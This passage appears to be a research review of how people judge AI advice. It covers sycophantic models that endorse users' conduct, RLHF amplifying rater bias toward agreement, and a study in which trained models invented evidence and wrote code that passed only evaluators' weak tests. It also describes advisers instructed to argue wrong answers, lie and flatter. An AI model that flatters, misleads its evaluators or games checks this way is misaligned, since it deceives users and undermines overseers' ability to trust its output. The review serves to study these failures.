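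Of the 121 participants, 88% put concern for others above personal success and power, so in half of the dilemmas the reasons-only adviser usually recommended the more self-interested option, such as taking the better-paid job or charging a friend for a piano performance, and gave an unselfish reason for it. Participants preferred that adviser more strongly in these dilemmas. Some may have liked it because it let them act in their own interest with a clear conscience.

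Participants' own explanations don't establish why people preferred the reasons-only adviser. Park and colleagues had language models sort 95 written comments about which adviser people preferred overall. The most common comment, from 31 people, was that the adviser matched their thinking, values or choices, and 10 of them had picked the reasons-only adviser. Eighteen people praised their adviser for weighing several sides, but only 5 of them had picked the reasons-only one. That is weak evidence against the idea that people preferred it because it offered an alternative. The researchers could have checked this directly if participants had recorded their own decision before reading any advice.

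The experiment also cannot show whether people chose well. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so it cannot measure how well people tell good advice from bad or whether they rely too much on the AI.

### Letting an adviser write or act

Participants then considered the same advisers for six new tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and deciding which job applicants should advance. For each task, they said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They also read about five friends who wanted advice, and decided whether to write back themselves or have an adviser draft a reply they could edit. This time they could turn down all three advisers, and they did not see what any of them would say.

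| Role | Chose no adviser | Lead of the full-match adviser over the reasons-only one |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about a dilemma, with replies on screen | Not an option | −8 points |
| Consulting on a new task | 12% | +7 points |
| Drafting a reply | 27% | +9 points |
| Acting on the person's behalf | 38% | +2 points |

The right-hand column counts only choices of an adviser. None of its three positive figures is statistically significant on its own, so no adviser was reliably the favourite for the new tasks. But the overall shift of about 13 points from the reasons-only adviser to the full-match adviser is significant.

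The table doesn't support the idea that people want a closer match when an adviser has more control. The swing had already happened when people were only consulting the adviser, a role much like asking, and the lead was smallest when the adviser would act. Park and colleagues caution that the tasks changed and that participants could no longer see the replies. The missing replies could explain the swing, because people can't pick the adviser that recommends what they want without seeing what each one recommends.

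The rise in people choosing no adviser is better evidence about control. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap of 26 percentage points. Drafting involved different tasks, so its 27% is harder to compare. People with stronger priorities among their values were more reluctant to get help with consulting and drafting. In the third of the sample with the strongest priorities, 17% of choices were to consult nobody and 41% were to write the reply unaided, compared with 5% and 16% in the third with the weakest. There was no clear relationship for acting.

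All of this delegation was hypothetical, so the figures describe what people say they would permit. The questions about consulting and acting also appeared together on one screen, which may have encouraged participants to answer them differently.

### Advisers that take the user's side

Park and colleagues asked about decisions that people had not yet made. People also ask assistants about things they have already done, often hoping to hear that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models tell people what they hope to hear, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how this affects them.

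Eleven models answered about 3,000 requests for everyday advice. On average, they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more than human advisers did. This evidently means percentage points, since The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate of 39%. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority for a typical model. The models also answered 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The tests date from 2025, so current assistants may behave differently.

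In two of the experiments, participants imagined having written one of four such posts. They then read a single reply saying that they were either in the right or in the wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the affirming replies without any instruction to flatter, then wrote the critical ones in the same style, using the human commenters' arguments.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote the hidden instructions in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. The model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as the opposite for the others. In the sample chats about a sibling left off a guest list, the affirming model praised the user's efforts to communicate, while the critical one called the exclusion unjustified.

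The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the affirming adviser than with the critical one. The scales have seven or eight points, and every difference is statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
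| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People preferred to hear that they were right, but not overwhelmingly. In the live chat, they rated the affirming adviser's quality 0.46 points higher, a difference of 9%, so the critical adviser must have averaged about 5 out of 7, even after eight rounds in which it was instructed to find fault with them. The replies changed people's view of the quarrel more than their view of the adviser, at least in the imagined cases. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those with the critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the affirming one.

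Cheng and colleagues also tested two possible countermeasures: replacing a warm, human-sounding tone with a neutral, machine-like one, and telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than another person. Neither detectably reduced the effect on people's belief that they were right or on their willingness to make amends, although the AI label made people trust the reply less and rate its quality lower. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, and many participants described the affirming model that way.

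The experiments had no neutral adviser, because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from liking praise, disliking criticism, or both. The live chat also had no independent verdict on who was at fault. The critical model found fault with everyone, including people who had behaved well, so it was no more responsive to the facts than the flattering one. Some of the extra willingness to make amends may have come from people who had done nothing wrong. The evidence that flattery distorts judgement is stronger for the imagined quarrels, where the forum had at least given a verdict.

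The conversations were also brief. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who took no part in the study, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng and colleagues also worry that, in the longer run, developers who train models on users' ratings may end up rewarding flattery.

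### Why people might welcome opposition and still prefer flattery

Park's participants seemed to prefer an adviser who opposed them, while Cheng's seemed to prefer one who took their side. Both findings can be true because the two studies involved very different kinds of opposition.

Suppose Maya's friend stayed home from the party. A week later, Maya is upset, and the friend asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong. A critic like the one in Cheng's experiments would tell her that she let Maya down. Park's reasons-only adviser would have told her before the party that staying home was a way to look after the friendship. That advice goes against the decision her values supposedly favour, but it doesn't accuse her of anything and assumes she is a caring friend.

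Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy broadly, as affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image, and they point out that a model can do this while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it rejects the claim but comforts the person. An adviser that recommends the unexpected option and praises the person's values could be flattering in the same way. None of the three advisers in Park's experiment blamed the person, but the critical adviser in Cheng's rejected the person's conduct and, implicitly, their good opinion of themselves, so we can't tell from the ratings which rejection people minded.

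The two models also used different arguments. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming model in the live chat raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical model did so much more often. The critical model's case against the user therefore rested partly on the other person's feelings. Nobody instructed it to start from what the user cared about, for example by telling a person who values loyalty that loyalty is a reason to call her brother. A critical model that did this might get better ratings, but neither study tested one.

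The studies also measured different things. Cheng's participants each met one adviser and rated its quality, their trust in it and their willingness to return. Park's participants compared three replies on screen and had to choose one adviser, which doesn't show how strongly they preferred it or whether they would follow its advice. They had also made no decision of their own in the experiment, so the reasons-only adviser contradicted nothing they had said or done. People in the live chat had a past action to defend, which probably made disagreement harder to take.

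If the simpler explanation of Park's result is correct, the two studies agree, since people in both favoured advisers who supported what they wanted to do. Cheng and colleagues also have much stronger evidence. They found their result in three preregistered experiments with random assignment and about twenty times as many people, while Park's result depends on inferring participants' decisions from a questionnaire. The preference for affirmation is therefore fairly well established for personal conflicts, at least among the Americans who took part, but a preference for principled opposition is still a hypothesis.

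Shared reasons are a poor guide to whether advice is right. In every dilemma, GPT-5.5 used each of the two values to argue for each option. Even when a reply used the value associated with the opposite option, human readers recognised the intended value 88% of the time, according to Park and colleagues. An assistant that has learned what someone cares about could use those concerns to support almost any recommendation. It could tell the man with the blood thinner to keep taking his pills because his family would suffer if he had a stroke, or to stop because his family would suffer if he bled badly. He might find either reason persuasive without learning which danger is greater.

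## Raters who compare two AI answers

A persuasive answer can influence how later AI models are trained. When a user marks one of two answers as better, the company behind the assistant can add that choice to thousands of others and use them to train its next model. Many more choices come from paid raters. Both groups make pairwise comparisons, often without being able to tell whether either answer is right.

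### From choices to scores

Developers train assistants on these choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the answers raters picked score higher than the ones they rejected. They then adjust the assistant until its own answers score well. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because training needs far more judgements than people could supply.

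The formula that links scores to choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, also use to study what happens when raters are biased:

P(raters pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If 75% of raters pick answer A over answer B, the odds are three to one and the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If 75% also pick B over a third answer, C, then A must score about 2.2 more than C. The formula then predicts that 90% of raters would pick A over C, even though nobody has compared those two answers.

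The scores depend only on how often raters pick an answer, so an answer that wins because it is correct gets the same score as one that wins just as often because it sounds correct.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Developers push the assistant towards high scores but penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira and colleagues describe the ideal result of this trade-off. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. β measures how strongly the developers push for high scores.

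Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer the reply that agrees, that reply scores 0.2 higher. The table shows how often the trained model would agree in this case, and how often if only 45% of raters had preferred agreement.

| Strength of training (β) | Agrees, if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Agrees, if 45% do |
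|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

At the strongest setting, a ten-percentage-point difference among raters separates a model that nearly always agrees with the false belief from one that almost never does. The same arithmetic is why RLHF can work with mediocre raters, since it also turns a slight preference for the truth into a reliable one.

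Developers can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several answers, and show the user the one with the highest score. If the scores differ only because some answers agree with the user, an answer that agrees will score highest, however small the bias. With eight candidates, there is an 83% chance that at least one agrees. Real scores also depend on many other things, which weakens the effect.

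A bias also does little harm when the starting model almost never gives the bad answer. If the model agreed with the false belief 0.1% of the time, training at a β of 10 would raise this to only 0.7%. But Shapira and colleagues report that score gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score.

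### Replies that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for such a bias in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its assistant more helpful (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or better supported by references, and then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which is close to the lean in the example above. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped a reply win, although GPT-4 judged which replies were truthful and may have made mistakes.

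The same team then tested whether raters could recognise a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand when threatened, and wrote requests in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one explaining why the user was wrong and the other arguing convincingly that the user was right. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

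The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across the whole set, it scored the agreeing reply above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. The 95% figure probably reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement, since the unexplained correction gave the user so little information.

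The crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, so those who picked the agreeing reply probably found it more convincing. Their choices don't show that they liked flattery. The agreeing replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that scored best. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that the model writing them was explicitly instructed to deceive.

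As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more inclined to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of several answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and shifted less towards the user's beliefs. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters cannot have caused all of it.

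In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families to find when one form of sycophancy appears. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the finding doesn't show that raters alone are responsible.

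It is unclear whether people want agreement or mistake it for accuracy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticised research on sycophancy for not measuring how people perceive it. Cheng and colleagues have since measured this for personal conflicts, which have no agreed correct answers. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered by Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), uses questions with known answers. It is designed for 800 American adults, who answer multiple-choice questions either on English and maths or on political and social facts that people often get wrong. After 30 of the questions, they see an AI's answer, state how likely it is to be correct, and give it up to five stars. The experimenters pay for accuracy and give participants a reason to rate honestly.

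Half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and half learn it afterwards. If someone knows an answer is wrong and still gives it extra stars for agreeing with her, she must value the agreement itself. If only people who don't yet know the correct answer give extra stars for agreement, they are probably taking it as a sign of accuracy. The trial also varies how often the AI agrees with people who are wrong, from 25% to 45%, while keeping its accuracy almost the same. The experimenters planned to run it in May 2026, and their registration includes no results.

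### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters can also miss mistakes because of how an answer sounds. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative or hesitant, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found in each text, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves.

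| Tone the model was told to use | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers' percentages seem to be based on only 50 to 60 texts per row, so the rise in the last column could be chance. But even if the true error rate was the same in every row, that would not explain why crowdworkers found three times as many errors in the hesitant texts as in the authoritative ones. Complex language had no such effect on how many errors they found.

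The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60p for each pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading two texts and checking both for several kinds of error, so few could have looked up much. The "experts" were the researchers themselves rather than specialists in the subjects, so the gap between them and the crowdworkers mostly shows what more careful checking would have found.

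Hosking and colleagues also asked separate groups of raters to score the texts for overall quality and for assertiveness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, though good texts may come across as more assertive. In an earlier batch of 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall quality score far more than a factual error did. Training a model on such scores would discourage refusals more than factual errors.

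People do better when they only have to say which of two answers is more accurate. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer from each pair. Non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. That is well above chance, but the experiment did not vary tone, so it doesn't show how often raters would still choose correctly if the flawed answer sounded more certain.

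### Training on human approval

While Hosking's crowdworkers judged answers from existing models, Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then measured whether people became worse at judging the models' output. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

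Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows overreliance, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to votes from a public leaderboard | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
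| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators had not become lazier. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for its wrong answer, whereas the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed on hard cases but passed the few tests evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

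Much of this result may come from faults in the training set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the reading passages short. In about 87% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could learn to favour correct answers, so training could only improve how the arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

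They then reran the version based on leaderboard votes with the full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern, in which the score rose while accuracy fell, disappeared.

This re-examination is limited too, because it reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. It also doesn't prove that the missing text caused the original pattern. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages short again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return. A milder version of the objection applies to the programming result, since the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

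Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when the source of the reward cannot tell right from wrong, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Much like a non-expert rater, a reward model that has never seen the passage can score an argument on how it sounds but not on whether the facts support it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that an assistant's misleading half-truths harmed people's decisions more after RLHF.

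### Length and style on leaderboards

Pairwise votes are also used to rank AI systems. On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard whose votes Wen and colleagues used, people submit their own request and vote on two models' answers. Companies use such rankings to evaluate and advertise their models. Wen and colleagues warn that the voters are often anonymous, untrained and willing to spend only a minute or so on a comparison.

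A leaderboard can use the Bradley-Terry formula with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Any feature that raters like will then raise a model's rank, whether or not it makes the answers more accurate. Length may be one such feature, since Hosking's raters gave higher scores to longer texts until repetition became a problem. Findeis and colleagues cite evidence that length also sways AI systems acting as raters.

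The statistical correction adds style to the formula. Suppose model M beats model N in 60% of votes, which gives it a lead of 0.41, and M's answers are usually longer. If the extra length alone is worth 0.30, as estimated from votes across the whole leaderboard, the corrected lead is 0.11. M would be expected to win 53% of votes against N if their answers were equally long. The same method can account for headings, lists or bold text. Sharma's analysis of 23 features was similar, but it explained choices between individual replies.

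The correction can also remove too much. If M's answers are longer because they explain more, part of the 0.30 was a reward for better explanations. No correction can recover information missing from the votes, so adjusting for tidiness won't reveal a wrong dose that no rater noticed.

### What comparisons do well

Developers have good reasons to ask raters to compare two answers instead of scoring each one. Raters don't need to decide what separates a three from a four, so a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better.

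In a direct test, raters agreed with each other only slightly more often when comparing two answers than when scoring them one at a time. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes how 33 computing students scored individual replies and, separately, compared the same replies in 720 pairs. Two students comparing the same pair gave the same verdict 59% of the time. When the researchers worked out preferences from the scores instead, students agreed 54% of the time, and the gap almost vanished after a correction for chance agreement. The test did not measure effort or accuracy, so comparison may still be quicker. The two formats are not interchangeable, since a student's direct choice matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time.

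Using many raters is a stronger defence. If raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. A reward model gets a similar benefit even with one rater per pair, because it learns from thousands of similar pairs and random errors largely cancel out.

Style can also be a legitimate part of quality. Findeis and colleagues point out that judging answers only by correctness would overlook differences in readability. A patient who can't follow a correct answer about his pills gains little from it. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is also encouraging, since a reward model fitted to ordinary users' votes helped raise accuracy by 23 percentage points once the relevant text was available.

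### When raters share the same error

Averaging works only if raters' mistakes differ. Suppose the wrong answer sounds better, so each rater has a 40% chance of picking the right one. A majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the result less accurate, even though it looks more certain. Similarly, Goldman's novice gains nothing from advisers who all repeat the same source.

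Majority voting can also miss errors that some raters noticed. Hosking and colleagues generally counted a text as flawed if most of the crowdworkers who checked it said so. If each rater has a 30% chance of spotting a mistake, at least three of five raters will report it only 16% of the time.

Agreement among raters is a common test of data quality, but it can't detect a mistake they all make. Hosking's crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the later comparison with the researchers suggests that such crowds miss most of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who do the same job under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which a check based on agreement would leave in the data. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority could lose the few who noticed the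 mistake.

### Giving raters the means to check

Giving raters more information can correct an error they share, which adding more votes cannot do. Findeis and colleagues tested this with AI raters, which many developers now use alongside people. Before choosing between two answers, the AI rater sees results from tools that check them. One tool splits an answer into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. Others run code or check calculations.

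On the pairs with planted factual errors, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time when it only had to name the better text, and 81% of the time with the web-search tool. More demanding instructions, which included writing its own answer before comparing the two, brought it to 78% without any tools and only 80% with the search tool. These instructions alone therefore produced most of the improvement. Across all the tasks, the tools helped in many cases but not all.

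Human raters might benefit from the same search results, but Findeis and colleagues gave the tools only to AI raters. Other researchers have AI systems write critiques of an answer for the people checking it. Either kind of help gives the rater a second AI output to judge. The web-search tool uses a language model to decide whether the pages it finds support a claim, so a mistake at that step could mislead everyone who uses the result.

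## An assistant that is always wrong, with and without feedback

Paid raters usually judge an answer once, but ordinary users return to the same assistant many times, so they might learn from experience how far to trust it even if they can't check individual answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. People had an assistant that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, and the researchers also varied whether people found out the correct answers.

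### Five conversations with one assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many were tricky. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it also moves forwards). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

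Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an adviser. For the first four, the researchers chose two questions the person had answered correctly and two they had answered incorrectly, mostly ones where the person had felt sure. The adviser argued for the person's answer on two of these and against it on the other two. On the fifth question, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the person's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the person switched.

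| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Answer under attack in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | AI right always, half the time or never; everyone got feedback | One the person was unsure of, right or wrong |
| 2 | 128 students | The same, but nobody got feedback | The same |
| 3 | 420 students | AI right always or never; feedback or none; conversation or one-line hint | The correct answer the person was surest of |
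| 4 | 386 US adults, 263 of them receiving advice | Adviser right always or half the time; AI or human; everyone got feedback | One the person was sure of, right or wrong |

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It had hidden instructions to argue for an assigned answer and build rapport, with permission to lie. Participants were warned in their instructions that the adviser might not always be correct. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but those in the first experiment averaged just over one minute and six messages.

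In one sample transcript, a person talks to an AI adviser that had argued for the right answer in all four of their earlier conversations. The person first chose the correct answer to the fifth question, but gave it up after the AI argued for the other option. The AI's goal in all five conversations was to get its assigned answer accepted, and the only difference in the fifth was that the assigned answer was wrong.

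### What feedback changed

The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because the researchers decided at random who got feedback. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Form of advice | Feedback, always right so far | Feedback, always wrong so far | No feedback, always right so far | No feedback, always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
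| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people who talked to the AI were about three times as likely to follow an AI with a perfect record as one that had made four errors. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong AI slightly more often than the one with a perfect record, but that 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

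People had answered the fifth question correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong option, so every switch in the table was a mistake. The figures therefore measure overreliance. The people who had correctly learned from their AI's earlier answers that it was reliable made the most mistakes.

People were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, they switched 95% of the time if the AI had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, in the second experiment, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. The people in the first experiment whose AI was always wrong still switched 61% of the time even though they had just seen it get four answers in a row wrong, much like the students who stayed with the Charlatan despite its errors. On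 a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if the person does the opposite of what it recommends.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their first two experiments fit this well, since feedback mainly reduced reliance on the bad adviser. The third fits less well because people who got feedback followed the always-wrong AI 27 points less often than people who got none, but also followed the always-right AI 29 points more often. With about 50 people in each group, that increase is hard to attribute to chance.

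Part of the fourth experiment directly tested whether a good record adds trust. The AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the fifth, after a perfect record, which is not a significant rise. But this comparison favours the first conversation, because the AI was arguing for the right answer much more often in that one. In a fairer comparison, which Jones and colleagues had not planned in advance, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%.

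Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but thought it about as likely that it had made errors (5.7) as that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The difference matters outside the laboratory because an assistant working against its user is unsafe, while one that makes honest mistakes on physics puzzles may still be safe for other uses.

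### One-line hints and human advisers

Some participants in the third experiment could not talk to the AI assistant and saw only a message from it naming one answer as correct. In the fifth round, 17% of them gave up a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 42% of those who could talk to the AI. Arguments and conversation therefore more than doubled the share of people who switched.

The adviser's record had a similar effect on hints, though. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much the record affected switching. People may have learned whether a source's answers tended to be right, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming any bond with the AI. The record affected changes in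 confidence slightly more in conversations, but that result was only just significant.

Human advisers were less persuasive than AI advisers. In the fourth experiment, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer in 83% of all conversations and the human adviser's in 65%. These totals include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

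The human advisers were other participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned them, so this is not a comparison between AI and experts. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One adviser claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

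Poor explanations may also be why a good record did not clearly help human advisers. In the fifth conversation, AI advisers that had always been right won 90% of disagreements, and those that had been right half the time won 55%. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who hears a right answer with a poor explanation may think the adviser was lucky. Participants may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and 94% of those with an AI adviser recognised that it was an AI.

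### Who gave in, and to what

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of two human coders. When an AI disagreed with someone, flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with winning them over. If the AI's first message complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, which would raise a 70% chance to 85%. The researchers looked at first messages because later praise might have been a reaction to someone who was already changing their mind. They also accounted for how the person had opened the conversation. But flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have caused people to change their minds.

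Misleading statements were also associated with success, although the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Conceding that the person had a point before correcting them was associated with failure, perhaps because the AI did this more with people who were already resisting. This second association disappeared when the researchers analyzed all the tactics together.

People who had been sure of their answer beforehand were best at resisting the assistant's arguments. Those who said they enjoy thinking hard also resisted a little better. People who reported more training in physics, logic or probability did not, even though they had answered more questions correctly on their own.

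### Judging an adviser when nobody reveals the answer

Without feedback, people can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung propose in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that trust forms this way, and that each agreement or disagreement counts most when the person is confident, because someone certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong. How well this works depends on whether the person and the adviser make the same mistakes.

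Suppose a woman answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 70 right. She feels sure of 50 answers, and 45 of those are right. She guesses on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Three advisers answer the same questions. Two work independently of her. The third learned from the same sources as she did, so it repeats all 30 of her mistakes and adds 10 of its own, spread evenly over the questions she got right.

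| Adviser | Adviser is right | Agrees with her overall | Agrees when she is sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, independent | 80% | 62% | 74% |
| Poor, independent | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| Poor, shares her mistakes | 60% | 90% | 87% |

She agrees with the good adviser when both are right (0.7 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.2), which comes to 62%. As long as the advisers are independent, ranking them by agreement correctly puts the good one first, and counting only the answers she feels sure of widens the gap between the two from 8 points to 16. But the adviser who shares her mistakes agrees with her more often than either of them. Counting only the answers she feels sure of doesn't correct this, because some of those answers are mistakes they share.

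Pescetelli and Yeung tested the account with 46 people who judged which of two boxes held more dots, over 500 rounds. Their advisers were right 80% or 60% of the time, and half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Overall, people rated the accurate advisers as more competent, and feedback made no detectable difference. However, among the 23 people without feedback, the preference for accurate advisers was not significant on its own (p = 0.07), so the ratings are only weak evidence that people can learn this way. In further experiments, the researchers gave advisers errors that overlapped with the participants' own, which distorted trust as the account predicts.

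People also choose advisers partly by how often the advisers agree with them. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung report nine experiments in which 360 people tried out two advisers and then chose between them question by question. Some tasks used dots, and others asked whether an event, such as the first four-minute mile, came before or after a given date. Even without feedback, people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they were also biased towards advisers who tended to agree with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people who had feedback overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one. Without feedback, some people preferred the accurate adviser and others preferred the one who agreed with them.

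This account also explains much of what happened in Jones's experiments without feedback. The always-right AI agreed with two answers that people had got right and disagreed with two they had got wrong. The always-wrong AI did the reverse. Each AI therefore agreed with the person twice and disagreed twice, mostly on answers the person had felt sure of. Anyone who judged by agreement would have trusted both equally, as participants did.

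Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced agreement, so their result doesn't show that people can never spot a bad adviser without feedback. But agreement would have been a poor guide anyway on questions this hard. People who were at least 90% confident were wrong 45% of the time. An AI that was always right would have agreed with 55% of those confident answers, and an always-wrong AI with 45%.

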